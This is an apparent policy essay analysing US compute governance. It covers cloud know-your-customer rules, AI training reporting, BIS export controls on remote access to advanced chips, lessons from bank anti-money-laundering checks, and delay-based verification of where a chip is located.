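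### Hackers on rented servers

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021) the day before he left office to address foreign hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move on before investigators can obtain records. The order, which did not concern AI, covered infrastructure as a service, the business of renting out computers on which customers run their own software. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules for verifying foreign account holders. Providers would have to keep each account holder's name, address, national identification number, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the network address and time of every log-in. The order set no minimum size and included free trials.

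The order borrowed terms from property law, requiring checks on any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee." Sub-lessees were a large part of the problem. The law firm Freshfields' commentary *Does the IaaS order represent the emergence of anti cloud laundering law* describes how one party buys cloud services and resells them to a second, who resells them to a third, until it is hard to trace who did what. Chips pass through similar chains of resellers, but a rented server changes hands in minutes rather than the days it takes to ship a chip.

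The Commerce Department missed its deadline for proposing a rule. It asked for comments in September 2021, received 21 of them, and published a proposed rule in January 2024, three years after the order. By then President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which added reporting on AI training to a rule originally meant to catch hackers.

### What the 2024 rule would have put on file

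The proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have made each American provider write and follow a customer identification program. Providers would have collected much the same data as under the 2021 order, except that BIS dropped national identification numbers as too burdensome to verify. They would also have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. A company with five equal partners has no 25 percent owner, so the provider would have had to judge who controlled it. Americans were exempt, but a provider could apply the exemption only after finding out that the customer and all its owners were American, so every customer would have had to answer some questions.

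Providers would have kept most of these records themselves until two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Once a year, each provider would have certified its procedures to the government, listed its foreign resellers and reported how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. Investigators would have asked for a particular customer's file when they needed it. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and a provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that it knew had not corrected its failings. BIS did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers, which would have left a good deal of computing power abroad outside the rule.

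Only the reports on AI training would have routinely sent customers' names to the government. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the protections around the finished model. Providers would have had to report what they had reason to believe as well as what they knew, and BIS would have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In one of BIS's examples, an American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits must file a report if it has reason to believe the credits will go toward such a model.

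BIS planned to define a "large" model, the most important threshold in the rule, in separate notices and to revise the definition as technology advanced. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, but companies commenting on the rule could not know how long that threshold would apply.

The department's cost estimate shows how little it knew about the industry it meant to regulate. The estimate ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, a more than 600-fold difference. For the low figure, officials counted 25 providers and assumed there were no American resellers. For the high figure, they added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud services. They could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers had that information. The annual certificates would have given the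 government its first proper list of cloud providers and resellers.

Industry groups disliked the proposal. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about its likely effects on internet companies, users who value their privacy and ultimately national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's goal but expected the measures to be ineffective. Some commenters in the earlier round had warned that skilled hackers would get around identity checks and that foreign customers might move to foreign clouds.

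The most useful advice seems to be in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise a customer who did not want to be reported could rent elsewhere, and American officials would lose sight of the training runs they were looking for. Matching rules would have been hard to get. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites a complaint by France's AI Commission that Biden's order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development abroad.

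*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy. Avellar and Grunewald, describing the law as of July 2026, found that the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, and treated customer checks by cloud providers as a future possibility. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the proposal's training reports, but the identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could take them up again without a new one. In November 2026, BIS used a separate measure to target some of the same customers, requiring licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies.

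### Reports from developers and cluster owners

Biden's order also required AI developers to tell the government about training runs under way or planned, the security around them, who held the finished models, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, according to BIS's later proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

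There were two regimes because they relied on different legal authorities. The cloud rule relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. BIS based the developers' reports on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president survey American industry's ability to support national defense. An American cloud provider would therefore have reported a foreign company's training run to the government, while an American company would have reported its own.

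BIS first sent a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. BIS kept the order's thresholds for computing power but, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), would have counted only clusters with links of 300 gigabits per second or faster. The order had set the minimum link speed at 100, so BIS's version would have covered fewer clusters. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports in a row with nothing new. BIS would therefore have noticed when a developer left the field, which it could not learn from a register that records only new entries.

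No company ever filed a quarterly report under the rule. A November 2024 copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* listed the rule as unfinished, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer order, Executive Order 14409, which expands government oversight of the most advanced models but keeps it voluntary and requires no license.

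### Customer checks as a condition of selling to China

The rule of January 2026 attaches customer checks to the sale of chips. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers applications for these and weaker chips case by case, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes these duties among them:

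- The exporter must confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access to the chips.
- It must submit the buyer's own KYC procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users.
- It must identify the buyer's remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, with their legal names, addresses, owners and any intermediaries.
- If the buyer sells AI as a service, the exporter must verify commitments that the buyer will not secretly transfer trained models or give prohibited parties remote access to them.

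The threshold here depends on the chip's performance, not on how much computing power a remote user rents. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a server builder, knows who is buying the hardware, but only the buyer has records of its own customers. The exporter therefore has to vouch for people it has never dealt with, relying on what the buyer tells it. The list shows users only as of the day of the application, so it probably goes out of date quickly.

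It is unclear how many such lists BIS will receive. In January 2026, Mayer Brown noted reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that Chinese officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary.

Avellar and Grunewald propose two ways to make exporters' checks more reliable. At present, exporters mostly collect a buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. In high-risk cases, an "enhanced" check would add the shareholders and their percentage stakes, the directors, the intended use and the addresses where the chips will run. The exporter would screen all of these against the government's lists of restricted parties, using commercial software that traces links between companies. The software's reliability depends on the quality of its data. Avellar and Grunewald present the method as a screen before the sale, which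 cannot monitor a customer afterward.

Their second proposal is to audit the checks. Independent auditors would write a report on each large customer, and BIS would compare the reports with its license and shipment records to find customers whose reports were missing. Otherwise, an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had crossed the size threshold. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors yet. BIS has already extended KYC up the supply chain. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes a January 2025 rule that introduced a customer vetting form and new reporting duties for the plants that make and package advanced chips.

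This kind of audit would be harder to run on a cloud company. BIS can check an exporter's account of a shipment against records held by carriers and customs. Only the provider and the customer have records of rented computing time, so an auditor would mostly be checking the provider's paperwork against the provider's own bills.

### What the provider knows and what it has to guess

A cloud provider knows the name on an account, the card or bank account used to pay for it, and the network addresses used to log in, but none of these establishes who the customer is. The name may belong to a company set up last month, and a network address shows where a connection appears to come from, which may not be where the user is.

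A provider's best information is how much compute it has rented out, because it bills for this. From the bill, it can calculate only the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. For example, 30,000 H100s rented for 96 days would perform about 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed, about 2.5 × 10^26 at full speed, and far fewer than 10^26 at 10 percent. The provider therefore cannot tell from the bill alone whether a customer who rented them crossed the 10^26 threshold. It can, however, rule out anyone who rented fewer than about 12,000 H100s over the same period, because those chips could not have performed 10^26 operations even at peak speed.

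That is already useful, because very few customers rent 12,000 H100s for three months. A provider could ignore nearly all its accounts and look closely at a handful. But many companies use more than one cloud, and each provider sees only its own bills. Somebody would have to add the bills together, which is the last of Scott's three operations. BIS could not have done so under the 2024 rule, because it would have received reports only on training runs that a provider already had reason to think were large.

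The bill doesn't show who owns the customer or what the chips are used for. The provider learns the owner's name from documents that the customer supplies, and may check it against a company register if the country has a good one. The same 12,000 chips could be training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering questions from the public. Unless the provider audits what the customer runs, it has to infer the purpose from the contract, the customer's line of business and the help that the customer's engineers ask for.

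### What banks' customer checks cost and catch

BIS borrowed from American banking rules, which have required banks to identify their customers for decades. Those rules included customer identification programs, a 25 percent ownership threshold and "red flags" before 2024.

Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, gave the most negative assessment of the banks' record in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Pol estimated that the world's rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals. Official figures are a little higher but still low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that states seize less than 1 percent of laundered money, probably about 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about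 1.1 percent of criminal profits.

Pol's percentage depends on a disputable estimate of how much money criminals make. Two years earlier, in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had argued that no credible estimate of the amount laundered exists, for the world or for any one country. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but the system would still look ineffective if criminals made only a fifth of what Pol assumed, because the share would still be less than half a percent.

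A more serious objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure. Customer checks may also deter criminals from using banks and give investigators evidence, and Pol's ratio includes neither effect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020 and estimated that more than 72 percent of their personnel had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wanted lighter rules, surveyed large American banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4 percent of their reports of suspicious activity led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

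These two findings are compatible. Investigators who already have a suspect often search the banks' reports, but the reports rarely lead them to new suspects. Bank KYC seems to work better as a source of records than as a warning system. That might have been good enough for the identity checks in the 2024 cloud rule, since their stated purpose was to help law enforcement obtain customer records. But the training reports were meant to serve as warnings, and the banks' experience is discouraging for that purpose.

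The GAO also examined compliance costs at 11 banks. Complying with the main American law took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs on average. If cloud providers' costs follow a similar pattern, KYC would slightly favor the biggest providers over smaller rivals.

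The best evidence on beneficial ownership comes from an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies discreetly, and wrote to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, but 48 percent of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22 percent contained no request for any identification. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States. A bank or cloud provider that later deals with a company formed without proper checks will receive genuine papers, but these may not reliably show who controls it.

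### Where clouds differ from banks

The most important difference is size. A launderer can divide money into small sums among many accounts, whereas a training run of 10^26 operations needs an enormous amount of hardware for weeks or months. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, 30,000 H100s for 96 days would cost about $140 million. A provider's salespeople and engineers already deal with a customer that large every week, so a thorough check would add little to the cost. BIS also believed that four large companies dominated the American cloud market, so officials could get to know their compliance departments far more easily than those of the country's thousands of banks.

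Hackers are much more like money launderers, because they need only a few cheap servers for a few hours and look like millions of other small customers. The 2024 rule would have applied the same identity checks to hackers and large buyers of compute, with no minimum size, though the checks are much more likely to work on the large buyers. A rule written only for AI could have started at several thousand chips and exempted nearly everyone else. Some customers would then have stayed just below the threshold, but they would have had less compute as a result.

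Banks have an easier task in other respects. They have to judge payments, and they can see the amount, sender and recipient of each one. A cloud provider can see how much compute it sells, but its customers expect it not to look at what they are computing, and many pay for technical protections against this. Courts can also freeze stolen money years after the crime. A provider that discovers a forbidden training run can cut off the customer, but nobody can take back the compute already used, and the customer may already have copied the model elsewhere. The check therefore has to work before or during the run. The 15-day deadline in the 2024 rule would have been early enough for a 96-day run, if the provider recognized the run when it began.

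Banks also work under a common international standard. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that inspects its members and publicly lists countries with weak controls. Enforcement is uneven, as the shell company experiment showed, but a customer turned away by one bank can expect checks at the next. Cloud computing has no equivalent body, so a customer who leaves an American provider may find one abroad that has no duty to check its customers.

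## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 instead regulates the chips such customers rent. A foreign data center may need a US license for its AI chips if it gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power.

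BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers the same chips as earlier rules but uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," because a recent executive order changed the official term.

### Why renting needed no license

In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending hardware, software or technical knowledge abroad or to a foreigner. A customer who sent work to somebody else's server and got back the results received none of these.

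BIS was much stricter about sales. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, traces the relevant test to November 17, 2023, when BIS began to require a license to sell advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even outside China. A Shanghai developer's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy 1,000 H100s, but could rent the same number from a nearby data center without one. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls," which seems right on this point.

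The law had also become confusing. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this Diffusion Rule but did not repeal it, and exporters were unsure which older requirements were still in force. A year later BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 test for Chinese subsidiaries still applied. The November rule rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips made abroad.

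The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over reports about personal conduct that included ties to a Chinese business associate. Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the affair in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The affair may have sped up the rule, but the idea was older. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that Washington might extend its controls to remote use, at some cost to operators in Southeast Asia.

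The rule's authorship was more unusual than its timing. According to the official press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret and enforce the rule.

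### What section 744.24 requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, makes the license for a chip depend on who will use the chip remotely. It still does not treat renting as an export. An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It has more than twenty members, including Iran and North Korea, but China is the one with a large AI industry.

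The duty can apply to a data center in any foreign country. An early article, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), wrongly described the restrictions as applying to data centers inside the embargoed countries. A data center in Virginia that buys its chips in the United States has not received an export, so the duty does not seem to reach it, even if its customers are Chinese. The 2024 proposal had the opposite gap, because it covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries.

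In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids learning the facts. An exporter therefore can't escape the duty by not asking questions. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies.

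If Nvidia sells chips to a Malaysian data center that takes on its first Chinese customers a year later, the rule requires a license at that point, because export law treats a change in a chip's use within a foreign country as a transfer. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A license is still required if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply under the rule.

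BIS will decide license applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. But a Chinese developer planning a training run can't rely on getting a license.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To find how many chips this is, an operator divides it by the TPP of one chip, calculated with the formula that BIS introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 are enough. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which the chips reach only by skipping zeros in the data. BIS does not count those speeds, and an operator who used them would get half the correct number of chips.

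This is a small amount of hardware. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each with 72 slightly faster versions of the B200, would exceed the limit, and nobody could detect five racks from outside a building. Biden's order, since revoked, required owners to report clusters only at 10^20 operations per second, more than 130 times the new limit. The Diffusion Rule used some smaller figures. According to a summary on JD Supra, exporters using one of its exceptions had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, or about 200 H100s, but that threshold applied to the chips in a shipment rather than the computing power customers can use, which the new limit measures.

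BIS says the limit is meant to catch computing power that companies could use to train or run advanced models. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But Chinese developers have trained good models with much less computing. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model of December 2024 says that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. That cluster had 2.7 times the TPP now allowed without a license. A cluster just under the limit would have needed about five months for the same work, instead of two. The threshold therefore looks low for a frontier training run, but reasonable if the aim is to slow down developers like DeepSeek.

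The 12,000,000 TPP threshold will also become stricter as chips improve. Going from the H100 to the B200 cut the number of chips needed to reach it by more than half, and the next generation will reduce that number again. Unless BIS raises the threshold, customers with ordinary business needs will eventually reach it.

TPP measures speed, which an operator can read off the list of chips it has rented out. The 10^26 threshold in the 2024 proposal instead counted operations performed, which a provider has to guess from the bill. However, a limit on speed ignores how long the chips are rented. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 25 times as many chip-hours as one who rents 10,000 for a day, but only the second exceeds the limit.

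The unit also leaves out much about a chip, including its memory. Nvidia's H200 has three-quarters more memory than the H100 and is better at running large models, but both count equally because their arithmetic speed is the same. BIS's other rule of 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, used TPP differently, setting a ceiling of 21,000 for a single chip. This let exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell the H200 to China. A Chinese company could in principle get permission to own H200s in Shanghai but be refused the use of H200s in Malaysia.

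### How one operator would decide

A hypothetical operator has 2,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and 300 B200s in nearby Batam, Indonesia. Four of its customers have some connection with China.

| Customer | Rents | TPP | Headquarters | Counts toward the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer's subsidiary | 500 H100s in Johor | 7.9 million | Singapore; parent in Shanghai | Yes |
| Game studio | 150 B200s in Batam | 5.4 million | Shenzhen | Yes |
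| Start-up with Chinese founders | 600 H100s in Johor | 9.5 million | Singapore; no parent | No |
| Online retailer | 400 H100s in Johor, to recommend products | 6.3 million | Hangzhou | Not if the exception applies |

The operator first looks up each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. The subsidiary counts because its parent is in Shanghai. The start-up doesn't, although its founders are Chinese and it rents more computing power than any other customer on the list.

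The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. If the retailer uses its 400 chips only for this purpose, the operator can leave them out.

That leaves 7.9 million TPP in Johor and 5.4 million in Batam, each under the limit. But the rule adds up the TPP of "linked" data centers. The operator needs a license only if it runs the two sites as one system, which brings the total to 13.3 million.

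Before relying on either answer, the operator would have to decide whether to add its Chinese customers' computing power together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Wiley's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. None of these customers comes near 12 million alone, but a cautious operator would add them up.

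The retailer could still change the result, with no change to its bill, by training a language model on some of its chips. It could then no longer claim that all 400 were recommending products. With all of them counted, Johor alone would reach 14.2 million TPP, and the operator would need a license whether or not its sites were linked.

### Definitions that can move the count

Before BIS could count anything under this rule, somebody had to decide how much computing power is significant, when two buildings are one data center and what makes a company Chinese. Scott's surveyors likewise had to define a holding before they could measure one. The first definition is only a number, but the other two leave more room for argument because they impose sharp lines on arrangements that businesses can change.

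Data centers are linked if their network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole." Adding such sites together makes sense because developers can spread one training run over several buildings. But most cloud companies connect their data centers to some degree and adjust the connections as demand changes. Two data centers might operate as a unified whole in March and separately in April, so an operator's answer to BIS could soon be out of date. The definition also covers only connected sites, so a customer that rents from several unconnected operators may be below the limit at each of them, and none of the operators can see the total.

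On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but companies that separate their computing power would be changing their networks in response to the rule, much as French householders changed their houses in response to the tax on doors and windows. Their networks may become less efficient. BIS might benefit, since Chinese customers would be easier to count if they had their own machines.

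The nationality test has a longer history of trouble. Scott's example of extreme coercion was the "Chinese" category in Dutch Java. The stakes are far lower for a company, and its headquarters is a more definite fact than a person's ethnicity. Still, the test simplifies a great deal by leaving out where a company's engineers work and who founded it. A large Chinese shareholder does not by itself make a company Chinese, although BIS wants operators to look for Chinese ownership and control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing about the May 2026 guidance, told exporters to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipment. The experiment with shell companies suggests this will sometimes be difficult, because many firms that set up companies do not ask who is behind them.

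A company can also move its headquarters. A young company with few assets can do so fairly cheaply, and its reasons may have nothing to do with chips, so BIS will have to decide which moves are genuine. The rule applies a similar test to companies that design chips. If the designer or its ultimate parent is based in certain places, the plants that make or package its advanced chips have fewer ways to show that a design is not meant for AI data centers.

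The recommender exception may be the hardest part to check, because it depends on what the chips are used for. The rest of section 744.24 relies on facts that an operator can find in a contract or a company register. For this exception, the operator has to trust the customer's description or inspect the customer's work, which many customers pay to keep private. Some of the Chinese companies with the largest recommender systems, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, also develop large language models. The same chips can do both jobs, and ByteDance has a strong reason to describe its rented capacity as recommendation.

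BIS will see only some of the operators' calculations. It learns about an operator's customers when the operator concludes it is over the limit and applies for a license. Operators that conclude they are under the limit have no reason to apply, so most of the mistaken and dishonest calculations will be in files that BIS does not hold.

### Five countries under license

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who uses them remotely. BIS cites the risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

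Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this license if the exporter reports the transaction. In the example, an American cloud company could install chips in Johor with a report, while a Malaysian rival there would have to wait for a license from BIS. The reports should give BIS a partial register of American-owned chips in the five countries. The exemption applies only to the country license, so an American company abroad that serves Chinese customers still has to check its own compliance with section 744.24.

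A license requirement for a whole country is imprecise, and BIS would not need one if it could tell which Malaysian buyers were likely to pass chips on. The French crown likewise billeted soldiers on whole towns when it could not assess individual taxpayers. The rule also threatens governments, as BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and that the consequences could include import restrictions and wider license requirements. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. Case-by-case review takes staff time, and the rule adds applications for five more countries.

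### Deadlines, and services that already exist

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The public has until January 19, 2027 to comment, and BIS can then revise the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up sites.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit before publication must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027. Those that don't "face future export restrictions." The comment period ends less than a month before the deadline, so an operator that hopes for a higher threshold can't count on getting it in time.

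BIS can't easily take back chips that an operator already has, but it can refuse to let the operator have more. This should worry a growing cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chip. An operator content to run its old H100s until they wear out has less to lose, though it might still face penalties under the export laws.

Operators may also dispute BIS's view of their earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data centers with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable." For years BIS had told companies that providing cloud access was not an export. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) told bona fide operators that, "until further notice," its new guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had. An operator that relied on this advice has reason to object if BIS now suggests that the arrangement was always unlawful.

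### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Chinese developers rented abroad to use Nvidia chips that they could not import. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published a few days before the release, described stopping this as the rule's purpose. Small customers can probably go on renting, at least where their operator has few other Chinese customers. Developers that need thousands of chips in one place for months are the most exposed, though BIS may still grant them a license.

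Feldgoise and Dohmen warned in 2024 that foreign customers would avoid American clouds if only American clouds had to report them. The November rule largely avoids that problem because it applies wherever the chips are, and a data center in Jakarta or Dubai is likely to use Nvidia chips too. Chinese developers that want to avoid the rule would need chips made without American technology. Huawei and other Chinese companies are trying to supply them, and the rule gives those companies more customers.

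## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

A chip register lists the address somebody reported. An official can check that address by traveling to the data center or asking the owner to mail in the chip. Delay-based location verification would check it over a network. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly enough must be nearby.

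Later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report compared several methods and favored timing over satellite positioning (GPS). GPS is far more precise, but a dishonest owner can fake it more easily, and export officials rarely need to know more than which country a chip is in.

### From a signed reply to a distance

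The landmark server must verify that the right chip sent the reply. Recent Nvidia data center chips, including the H100, can prove their identity by attestation, using a secret key stored inside the chip. The chip signs a message by computing a string of digits that only someone with the key could produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key.

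A location check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks it against the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

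Light travels through glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a chip is *d* km away in a straight line, the signal must travel at least 2*d* km there and back, which takes at least 2*d* ÷ 200 ms. So if the reply takes *t* ms, *d* can be at most 100*t*. A reply that takes 3 ms puts the chip within 300 km.

The formula ignores several delays that lengthen *t*, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. Cables follow coasts and roads, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 ms, the server can only tell that the chip is within 500 km, even if it is in the next room. Queue lengths vary from moment to moment, so the server should send many messages and use the fastest reply. If four replies take 31, 14, 11 and 9 ms, the chip is within 900 km.

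Subtracting the signing time from the measured delay gives a tighter bound on the chip's distance, but this is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than assumed.

The 200 km figure is for ordinary fiber, but radio signals through air cover nearly 300 km per ms, so a very cautious official would use 150*t* instead of 100*t*.

### A landmark server in Singapore

Suppose a company has registered H100s in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and BIS wants to know whether they are now in China. The nearest part of mainland China, counting the island province of Hainan, is a little under 2,000 km from Singapore.

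| Fastest reply | Greatest distance | Places the chip could be | Mainland China excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, Johor, Batam | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Also Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta | Yes |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | Also Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City | Yes, narrowly |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Also Shenzhen and Shanghai | No |

A 10 ms reply settles the question, because the chips must be within 1,500 km of Singapore even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply does not show that the chips are still in Johor, since the company could have moved them to Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore.

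A 40 ms reply rules out almost none of the places that concern BIS. It excludes Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, but not most of China's southern and eastern coast. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and if the cable route were 50% longer than the straight line, a chip there would reply in about 39 ms. A chip in Johor could take just as long if its traffic went through a distant router.

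A second landmark server would help narrow down the chip's location. Each server's reply time sets the radius of a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. If a server in Jakarta got a reply in 2 ms, the chip would be within 200 km of Jakarta, whatever the server in Singapore had measured.

### Why a slow reply proves so little

Timing can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because anyone who controls the network around the chip can delay its reply, while nobody can make a signal arrive before physics allows. Landmark servers are therefore more useful near permitted data centers, where honest owners want their chips to reply quickly, than near places where smuggled chips might be. For example, a server in Hong Kong, about 30 km from Shenzhen, could detect a smuggled chip in Shenzhen if the chip replied within 1 ms, but its holder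 would have every reason to delay the reply or not send one. Avellar and Grunewald would place landmark servers densely around countries with a high risk of diversion.

The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't find smuggled chips, and the owner has to provide the proof. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, present this as a service to owners, who get a cheap way to show they still have their chips. This could make up for a weakness of chip registers, which offer owners little in return for keeping their entries up to date. If BIS accepted fast replies in place of visits and mailed chips, law-abiding data centers would have a reason to take part.

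BIS would still have to decide what to do about chips that fail the timing check. Suppose a register lists a million chips abroad, of which smugglers have taken 10,000. If none of the smuggled chips passes, and 2 percent of the rest fail on a given day because they are broken, switched off or badly connected, then about 30,000 chips fail, and two-thirds of them are where they should be. BIS could not treat every failure as a crime, but it could use the failures to choose which chips to inspect. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a missing chip, it would need to ask owners to mail in about 230 chips picked at random from the whole register, but only six picked at random from those that failed.

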